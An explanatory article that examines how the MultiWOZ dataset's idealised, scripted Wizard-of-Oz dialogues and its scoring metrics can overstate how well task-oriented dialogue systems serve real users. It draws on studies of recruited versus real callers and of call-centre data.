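# How MultiWOZ's idealised dialogues can mislead the evaluation of task-oriented dialogue systems

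## What MultiWOZ contains and how systems are scored on it

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to help them complete a specific task, such as booking a table or finding a train. MultiWOZ, short for Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz, is a collection of about 10,000 such conversations in writing, with people playing both the customer and the machine. A group at the University of Cambridge released it in 2018, and researchers have used it since then to train and rank these systems. The best scores are now close to the maximum. How well they reflect the service real customers would get depends on what happens in the conversations and what the scores measure.

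### One booking, step by step

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) includes one of the conversations and the instructions behind it. A worker playing a tourist was given a list of tasks, called the user goal. The worker had to find an expensive restaurant in the centre of Cambridge that serves Asian oriental food, book a table for eight at 11:45 on Sunday, and get the reference number of the booking. After that, the worker had to find a college to visit and get its phone number, postcode and area.

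The tourist opens by asking for a restaurant, and the clerk asks which part of town. The tourist answers with the area, the price and the type of food in one sentence. The clerk offers a restaurant called Kymmoy. The tourist asks for a table for eight at 15:45 on Sunday, although the goal as printed gives 11:45. The clerk says 15:45 is full, so the tourist tries 11:45, and the booking goes through.

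*Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes the classical design for a program in the clerk's place as a chain of modules that runs at each turn. The first module finds values for slots, the attributes that the system tracks. In the tourist's sentence, the area is the centre, the price range is expensive and the food is Asian oriental. A second module adds the new values to the dialogue state, the set of slot values that the user has asked for so far. The system then uses the state to query a database, here for every restaurant with those three values. Depending on the results, a policy module chooses the next move (ask for more detail, offer a restaurant, make a booking), and a last module puts the move into words. When the tourist gives up on 15:45, the system has to change the time slot and keep the other five values. Many newer systems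 use a single neural network for several of these jobs.

Some slots, such as price range, narrow the search. Others, such as phone number, are details the user may want about a place once the system has found it. Systems get a separate score for each kind.

### The 2018 release

Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected the 10,438 dialogues in *MultiWOZ* from 1,249 paid online workers. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person, the wizard, plays the part of the machine. The wizard looked up answers in a database and typed the replies, while another worker played a user with an assigned goal.

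The conversations cover seven domains in and around Cambridge: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police. About a third of them (3,406) stay within one domain and average 8.93 turns, counting both speakers. The other 7,032 combine two to five domains and average 15.39 turns. MultiWOZ was large for its time; the biggest of the six earlier annotated collections in the paper's comparison had 2,425 dialogues.

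Budzianowski and colleagues divided the dialogues at random into 8,438 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing, but they kept dialogues in which the workers had not finished the task out of the development and test sets. They did this to make the comparison between systems fair, and it would indeed be unfair to blame a system for missing a goal that the human pair also missed. However, the exclusion also means that the test set contains no conversation in which the customer left without what they came for.

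Later releases, numbered 2.1, 2.2 and so on, mainly correct the labels.

### The happy path

In software design, the "happy path" is the course of a task in which nothing goes wrong. In a conversation, this means that nobody digresses, misunderstands the other person or changes their mind. Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024), in *CoPrUS*, criticise MultiWOZ for staying very close to the happy path. They describe its dialogues as "sterile" and almost free of miscommunication, and they used a language model to add some.

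The restaurant booking above fits the description well. Its one setback, the lack of a table at 15:45, was probably scripted too. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, note that the collectors sometimes told workers to refuse a booking and then accept a changed one. Budzianowski and colleagues also gave some tourists requirements that nothing in the database could meet, with a substitute to fall back on. The dialogues therefore contain obstacles, but they seem to lack ones that neither side had instructions for.

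The claim that MultiWOZ's dialogues are idealised is plausible but needs testing. Steindl and colleagues call the difference between these dialogues and real ones evident, but in the same passage say they know of no detailed research comparing real conversations with Wizard-of-Oz ones. They suggest that the dialogues are too good because workers were paid to produce good ones, but they don't count how often things go wrong in MultiWOZ or at a real information desk.

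### Scoring the dialogue state

The usual score for state tracking is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot in the predicted dialogue state is right. If a test has $T$ user turns, $B_t$ is the correct state at turn $t$ and $B'_t$ is the predicted one, then

$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[B'_t = B_t]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two states match exactly and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a tracker follows three of the tourist's turns from the restaurant booking and misses the change of time:

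| What the tourist does | Correct state | Predicted state | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describes the restaurant | centre, expensive, Asian oriental | the same | 1 |
| Asks for a table | the above, plus 8 people, Sunday, 15:45 | the same | 1 |
| Tries another time | the above, with 11:45 in place of 15:45 | still 15:45 | 0 |

Joint goal accuracy is 2/3, or 66.7%. At the last turn the tracker has five of the six values right but gets no credit for them. A second tracker that recorded the new time correctly, but recorded the wrong food at the first turn and never corrected it, would score zero, because the state accumulates and the wrong food would make all three turns incorrect. Each tracker makes one mistake, and either mistake would give the party of eight the wrong booking.

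Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, give a real example of a score that is much too harsh. A user wants a room at a hotel called Cityroomz for four people and two nights from Wednesday, and the tracker records all of this correctly. The reference state at that turn also lists the hotel's area and star rating, which only the clerk had mentioned. Because the tracker left them out, that turn and the three after it count as wrong and the conversation scores 2 out of 6, even though a booking made from the tracker's state would have been correct.

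This happens often enough to affect the results. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, ran one well-known tracker on the 999 test dialogues of version 2.1 and found the final state wrong in 642 of them, with the first error mostly near the beginning. They also re-ran ten trackers, which scored between 47% and 61%. Scoring each slot separately, the obvious alternative, is far too lenient. Dey and colleagues calculate that a tracker that never predicts anything would get about 81%, because most slots are empty in most conversations.

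Dey and colleagues also asked 11 people to say, for 100 test conversations, whether they were satisfied with how a tracker had followed the user. Their answers correlated only weakly (0.33) with joint goal accuracy, the field's main measure of whether a system has understood its user, though the study covered just one tracker and a small sample.

### Scoring the replies

The other standard scores rate the system's replies. At each turn, the system receives the recorded conversation so far and writes the next reply, with placeholders for names, addresses and prices. The user's next turn comes from the recording, whatever the system wrote.

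The Inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable entity, such as a restaurant or a train, in every domain of the user goal. The Success rate is the share in which it also gave all the details that the goal asks for. For dialogue $i$ and domain $d$, let $E_{id}$ be the database entries that the system's last offer could refer to, $G_{id}$ the entries that satisfy the user goal, $R_{id}$ the details requested and $P_{id}$ the details provided. In Nekvinda and Dušek's version, over $N$ dialogues,

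$$\text{Inform} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,\varnothing \neq E_{id} \subseteq G_{id} \text{ for every } d\,]$$

$$\text{Success} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,\varnothing \neq E_{id} \subseteq G_{id} \text{ and } R_{id} \subseteq P_{id} \text{ for every } d\,]$$

Nekvinda and Dušek work through a conversation in which the user's goal is to find a cheap Chinese restaurant and get its address and postcode. Four restaurants in the database match. The system tested, UBAR, is a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2. By the end of the conversation, UBAR's offer could refer to three restaurants, all among the four matches, so the dialogue counts towards Inform. UBAR's replies contain placeholders for an address and a postcode, so the dialogue counts towards Success too.

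UBAR also generates a confirmation that the restaurant is booked, although the user never gave a day, a time or a number of people. A real customer might well have turned up expecting a table. The goal did not include a booking, so the dialogue is still a full success on both measures despite the false confirmation.

BLEU measures the word overlap between the generated replies and the recorded ones. It comes from machine translation. With $p_n$ for the share of $n$-word runs in the generated replies that also occur in the recorded ones (counting no run more often than it occurs there), $c$ for the total length of the generated replies and $r$ for that of the recorded ones, the usual formula is

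$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Researchers use BLEU to measure the fluency of replies on MultiWOZ. BLEU includes a factor that penalises replies that are too short. Nekvinda and Dušek object that each reply is compared with only one recorded reply, while a good clerk could answer in many different ways.

In one example from their side-by-side listing of system outputs, a user said that the cuisine didn't matter but the restaurant should be expensive and central. The wizard replied with the number of such restaurants and a recommendation. SOLOIST also recommended a restaurant. UBAR gave the number of restaurants and asked what cuisine the user would like, although the user had just said it didn't matter. Counting placeholders as words, UBAR's reply shares a run of four words with the wizard's, while SOLOIST's shares no run longer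 than three. UBAR's reply therefore scores higher on four-word runs, the longest that BLEU counts, even though it is the worse reply.

To rank systems by a single number, researchers add the scores up. *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog*, *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (2019), gives the formula in general use:

$$\text{Combined} = \text{BLEU} + 0.5 \times (\text{Inform} + \text{Success})$$

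One point of BLEU therefore counts as much as two points of Success. A system that fails 20 more customers in every 1,000 can recover the lost score by matching the wizards' wording slightly more closely.

### Two readings of one score

The best system in the 2018 release was given the correct dialogue state at every turn. It had an Inform rate of 71.33, a Success rate of 60.96 and a BLEU score of 18.9, for a combined score of 85.05. *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) reports an Inform rate of 99.10, a Success rate of 96.20 and a BLEU score of 22.94 on the original version of the data, for a combined score of 120.59. Its system is built on the language model GPT-5.1. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports Inform and Success rates of 100%.

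Nekvinda and Dušek scored the human wizards' recorded replies and got an Inform rate of 93.7 and a Success rate of 90.9, or 97.9 and 96.6 under more lenient rules. The test set includes only dialogues whose task succeeded, so these replies should score 100 on both measures. The missing points come from the labels and the scoring, so a system that scores a few points higher than the wizards is not necessarily better at the task.

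A MultiWOZ score measures how well a system does on this test set, though the scoring has some problems. The score misleads when people read it as a measure of how well the system would serve real users, who have not read a user goal and who react to what the system actually tells them. Budzianowski and colleagues warned in 2018 that evaluation without real users can often mislead, and gave this as their reason for reporting three measures instead of one. Zhang and colleagues ran a small study with real users alongside the benchmark, and they list the reliance on simulated interactions as a limit on what they can say about practical use.

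Both ways of testing are in current use. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues took the user's turns from the dataset, as most earlier work did. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds MultiWOZ as an environment in which the system has to make the booking. The system's actions change the database, a simulated user (a program that plays the customer) responds to what it says, and a final check establishes whether the database is in the right state. With the same language model as the agent throughout, task success ranged from 44.7% to 67.2%, depending on the simulated user. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder and used a different model, so the gap between these figures and the 96.20 above does not measure the error introduced by testing with user turns from the dataset.

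## How the collection procedure produced cooperative users

The customers in MultiWOZ know what they want, ask for it plainly and take a substitute when they can't have it. Much of this behaviour comes from the way Budzianowski and colleagues collected the dialogues. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) shows part of one dialogue next to its user goal, so a reader can trace what the customer says back to the instructions. The customer in this dialogue wants a cheap hotel with free parking and wifi, for six people and three nights from Tuesday.

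### Sampling the goal

Budzianowski and colleagues started from the ontology, which lists the slots in the database and the values that each slot can take. They drew the requirements for each goal from it at random, and for services that take bookings they added a booking with some probability. The tourist therefore has no reason for wanting parking, and no way to judge whether a better location would make up for losing it. The tourist is also unlikely to ask whether the hotel accepts dogs, because the database has no field for dogs and so no goal mentions them. (This is part of what researchers call user familiarity bias: the users in a dataset ask only for what the system can do.)

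A sampled goal describes a customer with a definite item in mind, but real customers are often less decided. *Frames* (El Asri, Schulz and colleagues, 2017), which presents a collection of conversations about holiday bookings, cites research on online shopping in which some visitors arrived with a definite item in mind while others came to compare and explore.

### Putting the goal into words

Software then turned the slots and values into English sentences, and some of its English was odd. The hotel dialogue shows what workers could do with it:

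| Wording of the goal | What the tourist typed |
| --- | --- |
| "in the cheap price range and should be in the type of hotel" | "has cheap price range it should be in a type of hotel" |
| "6 people and 3 nights starting from tuesday" | "6 people 3 nights starting on tuesday" |
| "If the booking fails how about 2 nights" | "how about only 2 nights" |

The tourist copied the phrase "in a type of hotel" from the template, which mistakenly joins the slot "type" to its value with words that suit an area or a price range. People wouldn't phrase a request that way unprompted. The tourist also keeps the template's order, giving the price and type first, then parking, then the booking details, then the fallback. But the copying isn't complete, because the tourist says "oh, and i need parking" as if it had just come to mind, and books the room without ever mentioning the wifi.

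Copied wording probably makes dialogue state tracking easier. The phrase "cheap price range" contains both the slot's name and its value. If a tourist instead wrote "nothing fancy, we're students", the tracker would have to infer the price range.

De Vries and colleagues also give the milder example of a user who writes "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". They think most people would just say "Chinese restaurant" or "Chinese food". That seems right, but it is their judgement, and they do not count how many of MultiWOZ's turns follow the instructions this closely. Budzianowski and colleagues did discourage plain copying in some goals by mentioning a value only indirectly. These goals ask for a restaurant in the same area as the hotel, or a table for the same group of people, so that workers would refer back to earlier parts of the conversation as people normally do.

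The website revealed the goal to workers playing the tourist in stages, depending on the number of turns so far, to avoid overloading them. Within a domain, it showed the booking details together with the search requirements. Revealing the goal in stages discourages the tourist from jumping ahead or planning two parts of the trip together. For example, a worker who cannot yet see that the goal includes a train has no reason to ask for a hotel near the station.

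### The clerk's form and the relay of workers

At each turn, the worker playing the clerk read the tourist's last message, entered the requirements in a web form and got a list of matching places, then typed either a question or an offer. The form kept the entries from earlier turns. It also served as the label for the dialogue state, so the state did not have to be labelled separately.

However, the form has boxes only for slots. If the tourist had mentioned that one of the six people used a wheelchair, the clerk would have had nowhere to enter it and would have found nothing about it in the results. A clerk's easiest response to such a remark is to steer the conversation back to price and area.

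The workers playing the tourist and the clerk also changed from turn to turn. Budzianowski and colleagues followed a procedure from *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016), in which each worker read the conversation so far, typed a single turn and left. No worker had to wait for a partner, so many dialogues could progress at the same time. Wen and colleagues used the procedure to collect about 680 dialogues in roughly three days for only around 400 dollars.

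Workers in a relay like this have little reason to get frustrated. A customer whom the clerk has refused twice may become short-tempered or give up, but a worker who joins at the seventh turn has not been refused anything. That worker has also just read the previous six turns in one go, so is less likely to have forgotten or misread something. Wen and colleagues observed that the arrangement seemed to encourage workers to "learn and correct each other". Steindl and colleagues, however, find the near-absence of miscommunication in MultiWOZ even less realistic because several people wrote each dialogue, presumably since every handover is a chance for confusion. Both effects may exist, but neither group measured them. Budzianowski and colleagues say only that a small proportion of the dialogues were incoherent.

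### Corrections and deletions

After the collection, other workers labelled what each turn did (informing, requesting, booking and so on). They could also report errors, such as a tourist who had not followed the task or a confusing message, and the team corrected many of these. Further tests checked that the information in a dialogue matched its goal. The team also ran automatic checks for very short messages, short dialogues and missing turns, and corrected or deleted every case they found.

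Some of this cleaning was necessary, since a missing turn is a recording fault. But many people type very short messages, and a short dialogue may be one in which the customer gave up. A tourist who departs from the goal is no use for a benchmark that scores systems against that goal, yet real customers do ask for the wrong day, and a good clerk sometimes notices. Budzianowski and colleagues do not say how many dialogues they changed or removed, so it is hard to tell how much irregular behaviour the workers originally produced.

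Later collections kept the practice. *JMultiWOZ* (2024), a Japanese dataset of the same type, removed dialogues in which the clerk's final search did not match the user goal and others in which a worker had misread the goal.

### The designers' reasons

Budzianowski and colleagues wanted natural conversations, so they had a person play the clerk, which let the tourist write freely and expect to be understood. They had considered two other methods. One was to have a simulated user talk to a simulated system, then turn the exchange into English with rules or paid writers. This can cover every possible outcome in a domain, but the conversation flows only as naturally as the engineers make it. The other was to record people using an existing system, such as a telephone line for bus times. This requires a working system, and if that system can interpret little of what people say, they learn to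 use simple phrases, which end up in the data.

For realism, they also gave some tourists impossible requirements. In their sample goal, the tourist wants a moderately priced restaurant serving Australasian food in the same area as the hotel. The goal then gives a fallback: "If there is no such restaurant, how about one that serves british food".

This gives the clerk some bad news to deliver, but the goal already specifies how the tourist will respond. A real customer might ask about other options, try another part of town, pay more, or decide to eat at the hotel. In the hotel dialogue, the clerk suggests either another day or a shorter stay, and the tourist takes the shorter stay because the goal provides for two nights. The system under test has to change one value and search or book again, but it does not have to help the user decide what to do.

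Frames gave its users more freedom at this point. El Asri and colleagues also made some goals impossible, and in those cases the user either got a fallback, such as spending 200 dollars more, or ended the conversation. The instructions allowed users to leave at any time and to reject every option.

Budzianowski and colleagues also chose a large workforce deliberately, because they thought that with many workers they would have less need to encourage varied behaviour artificially. In Frames, which had 12 participants, one goal encouraged variety by casting the user as the world's best Pokémon hunter, booking a trip to catch a valuable specimen. But a workforce of over a thousand strangers needs goals that are easy to follow and a search page that is easy to use, and these features keep the conversations so orderly.

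### Kelley's calendar

The Wizard-of-Oz method is much older than online crowd work, and it originally relied on deception. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) used it to develop CAL, a calendar program that accepted typed English. The participants, who included a Jesuit priest, a symphony conductor and an auto repair manager, believed that a program was answering them. In fact, Kelley was intercepting their messages in another room and supplying the answers.

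In the first round, Kelley simulated the whole program himself. In the second, 15 people used a partly built version. He stepped in when it failed, and after each session he extended it to handle what that person had typed. Six new people then used CAL without his help. No participant seriously doubted that the computer was working alone, even when its replies contained spelling mistakes.

The participants entered their own appointments for the next two weeks or so. Kelley asked for at least ten but gave little other instruction, for fear of "priming them with language that was not their own". Such priming occurred in the MultiWOZ hotel dialogue. Kelley did not avoid it entirely, since participants had a two-page overview with sample phrases, and about half said they relied on the examples. Seven mentioned modelling some of their messages on the program's replies.

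Kelley scripted some changes of plan as well. If a participant made none, he asked them over the intercom to pretend, for example, that Bob Jones wanted to move his three o'clock meeting to Thursday, and to say what time would suit. The request was artificial, but the participant had to look at a real calendar and find a time. In MultiWOZ, the goal specifies both the need for a change and the new value.

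Kelley counted a breakdown in communication as a failure of the program or its designer, whereas in MultiWOZ a confusing message was an error for the annotators to report. Some people typed semicolons in times because a colon required the shift key, so Kelley made CAL accept semicolons. He also kept a collection of difficult messages and re-ran the program on them after making changes. CAL's final score therefore comes from unedited messages. It handled between 86% and 97% of requests correctly, depending on how strictly he counted.

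Kelley's method could not have produced MultiWOZ. His six final participants typed a total of 327 messages, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. MultiWOZ has 115,434 turns, and training the neural networks of 2018 required data on that scale.

MultiWOZ's tourists may also have written more politely and grammatically because they were writing to a clerk. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite or formal than messages to assistants built on language models, and 5.3% more grammatical. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations with AI systems on all sorts of tasks, users were blunt in 81.5% of conversations and polite in 5.6%. A system that does well with MultiWOZ's full sentences may do less well with terse commands.

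De Vries and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, a collection departs from real use if its users know about the wizard. They did not count this against any dataset, because they doubted that people in 2020 would believe that such slow replies came from a machine. But the deception could still work that year. In *CRWIZ* (2020), an online collection where a hidden worker played a robot's assistant, one participant complained that "The AI in the game was not helpful at all".

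### Ecological validity

De Vries and colleagues put the general problem in terms of ecological validity, an idea from psychology: the degree to which a finding holds in the natural setting it is meant to describe. They propose a procedure in four steps for research on systems that people operate through language:

1. Find a group of people who would benefit from using such a system for a particular task, compared with the other ways of doing it.
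2. Record members of this group doing the task with a wizard in place of the system.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Have people from the same group use the model, and measure how satisfied they are.

They then describe five common ways in which datasets depart from this:

- A program generates the language, which tends to be repetitive or hard to read.
- The task is artificial, such as a game of finding a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions.
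- The people in the data are not the people who would use the system. For one dataset of questions about pictures, partly inspired by the needs of blind people, sighted workers wrote questions meant to stump a "smart robot".
- Scripts limit what can happen, or their wording primes the users.
- The user gets only one turn.

De Vries and colleagues list MultiWOZ under the problem of scripts and priming, but they note that a dataset often has several of the problems they describe. MultiWOZ arguably also has the wrong users, since the workers were not planning a trip to Cambridge.

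Their specific claims about MultiWOZ are mostly right, though some are loosely worded. They write that the search for a hotel or restaurant "cannot take more than two turns". In their own example the tourist has already written three messages when the first booking fails, so the limit must be on attempts, as the example's caption says. They also write that users always finish one reservation before starting the next, and so never reconsider a restaurant in light of the train times. The goals and the staged display do push workers to book in this way, but they give no count to support "always". They also did not test their main worry, that models trained on MultiWOZ would struggle in situations the scripts do not cover, which they call possible, "and perhaps even likely".

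The objection is strongest where the script removes a decision from the conversation, such as whether a tourist should shorten their stay or book a more expensive room. Rewording the dialogues would not restore these decisions. Clumsy wording is a smaller problem, because modern language models have been trained on many ways of asking for a cheap hotel.

### The effect of pay

Steindl and colleagues think pay also helped make the dialogues too good. They compare the effect to social-desirability bias, the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. A worker playing a tourist would then avoid being vague, rude or forgetful, because that would look like bad work.

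This is plausible, but it is an inference from the setting. Steindl and colleagues did not measure the effect on MultiWOZ, for example by giving the same goals to workers under different terms of pay. The rest of the procedure would produce tidy dialogues even if workers had no wish to please. A worker with a complete list of requirements, one turn to write and a prepared answer to each setback has little opportunity to be difficult.

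Evidence from another dataset, *STAR* (Mosig, Mehri and Kober, 2020), suggests that what workers are paid to do matters more than the fact that they are paid. Mosig, Mehri and Kober also hired workers on Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace used for MultiWOZ, but sent users new instructions during the conversation. These might tell a user to make small talk or change their mind about the size of an apartment, or inform them that a burst water pipe had just closed their hotel. Of the 4,152 dialogues about a single task, 1,464 include complications of this kind. In one stage of the collection, the best 10% of workers earned a bonus for following their instructions well and for being creative as users. STAR's users also have a vocabulary 3.6 times as large as that of MultiWOZ's users, though the dataset covers not quite twice as many domains.

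Paid workers will therefore produce untidy conversations if asked to. But Mosig and colleagues scripted these complications too, so STAR cannot show how often the same workers would have strayed from the task if left alone. Frames offers slightly better evidence of this because its participants, who were also hired, had looser instructions. Some of them asked for things the database did not cover, such as a room with a view of the city.

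## How real users differ from recruited ones

Most of the evidence on how real users differ from recruited ones comes from telephone services, and some of it predates MultiWOZ. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) defines real users as people with a personal need for what a system offers and a goal of their own, a definition that no users in MultiWOZ meet.

Eskenazi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two conversations about restaurants in Cambridge. In both, the caller asks for Eritrean food and the system asks whether they want any kind of food. The paid caller says yes, while the real caller objects, repeats the request and explains that Eritrean food is like Ethiopian. The real caller's reply seems to be an invented illustration, but the paid caller's reply makes sense for someone who wants to finish the call and loses nothing by agreeing, because they never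 wanted Eritrean food.

### The Let's Go bus line

Let's Go was a telephone program from Carnegie Mellon University that gave bus times in Pittsburgh at night and at weekends, when the transport authority's operators were off duty. It asked callers where they were leaving from, where they were going and when, then searched the timetable. This task is much like finding a train in MultiWOZ.

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, compared calls from recruits and the public to the same version of the program. To make their laboratory experiment typical, they surveyed 15 earlier papers and copied what most of them did. They recruited 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh, gave each three trips to ask about in a fixed order, and paid them for taking part, with no bonus for success. The recruits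 called from a landline in the laboratory. They saw their trips as maps and pictures, so that the instructions would not influence their language. After excluding calls in which someone had done several tasks at once, the researchers compared 102 calls from recruits with 200 from the public, taken from four days of normal service.

The recruits completed an estimated 80.7% of their tasks and the real callers 67%, so the real callers failed about 1.7 times as often, even though one of the three laboratory trips required a change of bus, which the program was not designed to handle. These estimates are rough because Ai and colleagues counted a call as complete if the program had collected enough information to search and had then announced a result, even if the result was for the wrong bus.

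The recruits took more turns and spoke for longer in each, which Ai and colleagues take as a sign of patience. Real callers interrupted more, asked for help more and pressed more keys on their phones. Most real callers answered the opening question, "What can I do for you?", with a route number, because they already knew their bus and only needed the time. The recruits, who had just looked at a map, often started with a place. Of these opening utterances, 20% from real callers contained only background noise, compared with 2% from recruits.

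Recruited and real users gave the program information at similar rates, and the program asked questions and confirmed answers at similar rates with both. Ai and colleagues concluded that the structure of the conversations was much the same, and that a simulated user trained on recruits might do well enough if it only had to choose moves such as giving a destination. MultiWOZ's sequence of questions and answers may therefore be more realistic than its wording. But after its opening question, Let's Go led callers from one item to the next, so even impatient callers had few moves to choose from.

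### A ranking that changed with the callers

Three years later, the same bus information line provided a test of whether recruited users at least rank systems in the same order as real users. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, reports on four systems that different teams had built for the line. In the controlled test, the callers were mainly speech researchers from around the world, most of whom did not know Pittsburgh. They worked through eight scenarios, presented mostly in pictures, and called each system twice. The organisers then dropped one system, a student's class project with connection problems, and put the other three on the real line for 14 days each in July and August.

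This time people checked the results by hand. A call succeeded if the caller got the right bus or was correctly told there was none, with some leeway, such as accepting a stop within 15 minutes' walk. The table gives standard errors in brackets. Word error rate is the number of words the speech recogniser got wrong, missed or added, as a percentage of the words spoken.

| System | Completion, controlled | Completion, live | Word error rate, controlled | Word error rate, live |
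| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SYS1 | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | 27.5% | 35.7% |

All three systems did worse with real callers, but the drops for SYS1 and SYS4 were within their margins of error. SYS3 dropped 24.8 points, nearly six standard errors. It had led SYS4 by 14.8 points in the controlled test but trailed it by 7.3 on the live line. Both differences are about 2.5 standard errors, so the reversal is probably not due to chance. A transport authority that relied on the controlled test would have chosen SYS3 over SYS4, which did better with real callers.

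Much of the fall seems to come from speech recognition. SYS3 and SYS4 recognised the researchers about equally well, but SYS3 had much more trouble with the public. Black and colleagues found that success declined similarly in all the systems as word errors increased. They think SYS4's design probably helped, because it asked for one item at a time and its real callers averaged 1.63 words per turn, against 2.22 for SYS3. SYS3 asked for the fewest confirmations and was the quickest, at 80 seconds a call, which may have suited researchers, who know how to talk to such a program.

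The errors could be serious for the caller. In about 18% of its real calls, SYS3 wrongly said that a bus didn't run or that it had no information on the route, but it never made these errors in researchers' calls.

The scoring makes the live figures look too low because it counted a call that ended without an answer as a failure, even if the caller had hung up because the bus had arrived. The order of the systems still changes when all such calls are left out, with SYS3 falling from about 91% to 75% and SYS4 from 83% to 81%.

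MultiWOZ involves no speech recognition, so these figures cannot be used to correct its scores. The risk to the ranking still applies, because a system that depends on cooperative users will do well in any test that supplies them. The same effect seems to appear in written customer service, where *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

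### Five call centres

Companies rarely release their customers' conversations, but in *NATCS*, Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023), who work at Amazon, were able to compare public datasets with transcripts of real calls between customers and human agents at five call centres in retail and finance.

| Measure | MultiWOZ | Real calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns per conversation | 13.7 | 52.8 to 100.1 |
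| Words per turn | 15.4 | 14.5 to 17.9 |
| Lexical diversity | 43.0 | 30.8 to 38.4 |
| Perplexity, model not trained on the dataset | 14.6 | 22.4 |
| Perplexity, model trained on the dataset | 6.8 | 15.5 |
| Turns that advance the task | 70.5% | 27.7% |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives each piece of text $w_i$ the probability $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ after reading what comes before it, then over $N$ pieces

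$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 6.8 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely continuations. Gung and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a small model with 125 million parameters. Training it on samples of MultiWOZ more than halved its perplexity on that dataset, while doing the same with the real calls reduced perplexity on them by less than a third. MultiWOZ therefore seems to have more regularities for a model to learn, as one would expect when software generates the goals from templates and workers copy some of the phrases.

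MultiWOZ scores higher than all five call centres on lexical diversity, so real conversations are not richer in every respect. The measure estimates how varied the vocabulary is, and it depends less on text length than a simple count of different words does. Gung and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible reason is that people on the phone say "okay" and "let me see" a lot. Another is that the real transcripts had personal details removed, whereas MultiWOZ is full of hotel and restaurant names.

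The last row of the table probably matters most for a dialogue system. Gung and colleagues counted the turns that make a request, or that ask for, give or confirm a detail needed to fulfil one. A real call has about 23 such turns, compared with about 13 in a MultiWOZ dialogue (a figure they estimated with a classifier), but the call is also much longer. MultiWOZ therefore gives a system little training in recognising turns that contain nothing it needs to act on.

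To find out what fills the other turns, Gung and colleagues read ten real conversations and listed the complications they saw, which they call discourse complexities. They then paid people to act out or write customer-service calls with these complications, and set a minimum share of conversations for each:

| Minimum share | Complication |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | Small talk |
| 30% | The customer asks a follow-up question; the customer describes a problem without making a request; one side asks the other to wait while they look something up |
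| 25% | The customer gives background details; the agent asks for several things at once |
| 20% | The agent corrects the customer about a product or service |
| 15% | The customer gives more information than the agent asked for |
| 10% | The customer changes the request; changes a detail; makes several requests; makes several requests at the very start; gives several values for one slot |
| 5% | The customer gets frustrated; calls back about an earlier conversation; lacks a detail that the agent can do without; lacks a detail that the agent needs; only has to confirm details that the agent already has |

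The list is useful, but the percentages are weak evidence about real customers. All ten conversations came from one call centre, and a single conversation is 10% of the sample, so the lower figures, such as 5%, must be guesses. Some of the complications also occur in MultiWOZ. For example, the tourist who booked Kymmoy gave the price and the type of food when the clerk had only asked about the area.

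Gung and colleagues also tested whether the difference between datasets affects a trained system. They trained classifiers to recognise the moves that advance a task and ran them on real calls. They scored the classifiers using F1, which combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds.

| Training data | F1 on real calls |
| --- | --- |
| SGD, written dialogues based on software-generated outlines | 31.6 |
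| NatCS, the acted calls | 54.1 |
| Real calls from other domains | 59.6 |
| Real calls from the same domain | 64.2 |

The classifier trained on SGD found only 26% of the moves. Gung and colleagues did not train one on MultiWOZ, so we can only guess how it would have done. It might well have done about as badly, since both datasets consist of short written dialogues in which nearly every turn concerns the booking.

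The people in NatCS were acting and didn't need anything, yet their conversations closed about four-fifths of the gap between SGD and real calls from other domains. This is surprising if the main problem with recruited users is that they don't need anything. For training a classifier, it seems to matter more that the conversations sound like phone calls than that the customers have real needs.

### The effect of speech

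The call centres differ from MultiWOZ in several ways at once, because people spoke, had different problems and were real customers. *SpokenWOZ* (Si, Ma and colleagues, 2023) comes close to isolating the effect of speech. Its 250 recruits held 5,700 conversations by phone, with goals generated from templates and the same database as MultiWOZ. It keeps MultiWOZ's seven domains and adds one in which the agent takes down personal details.

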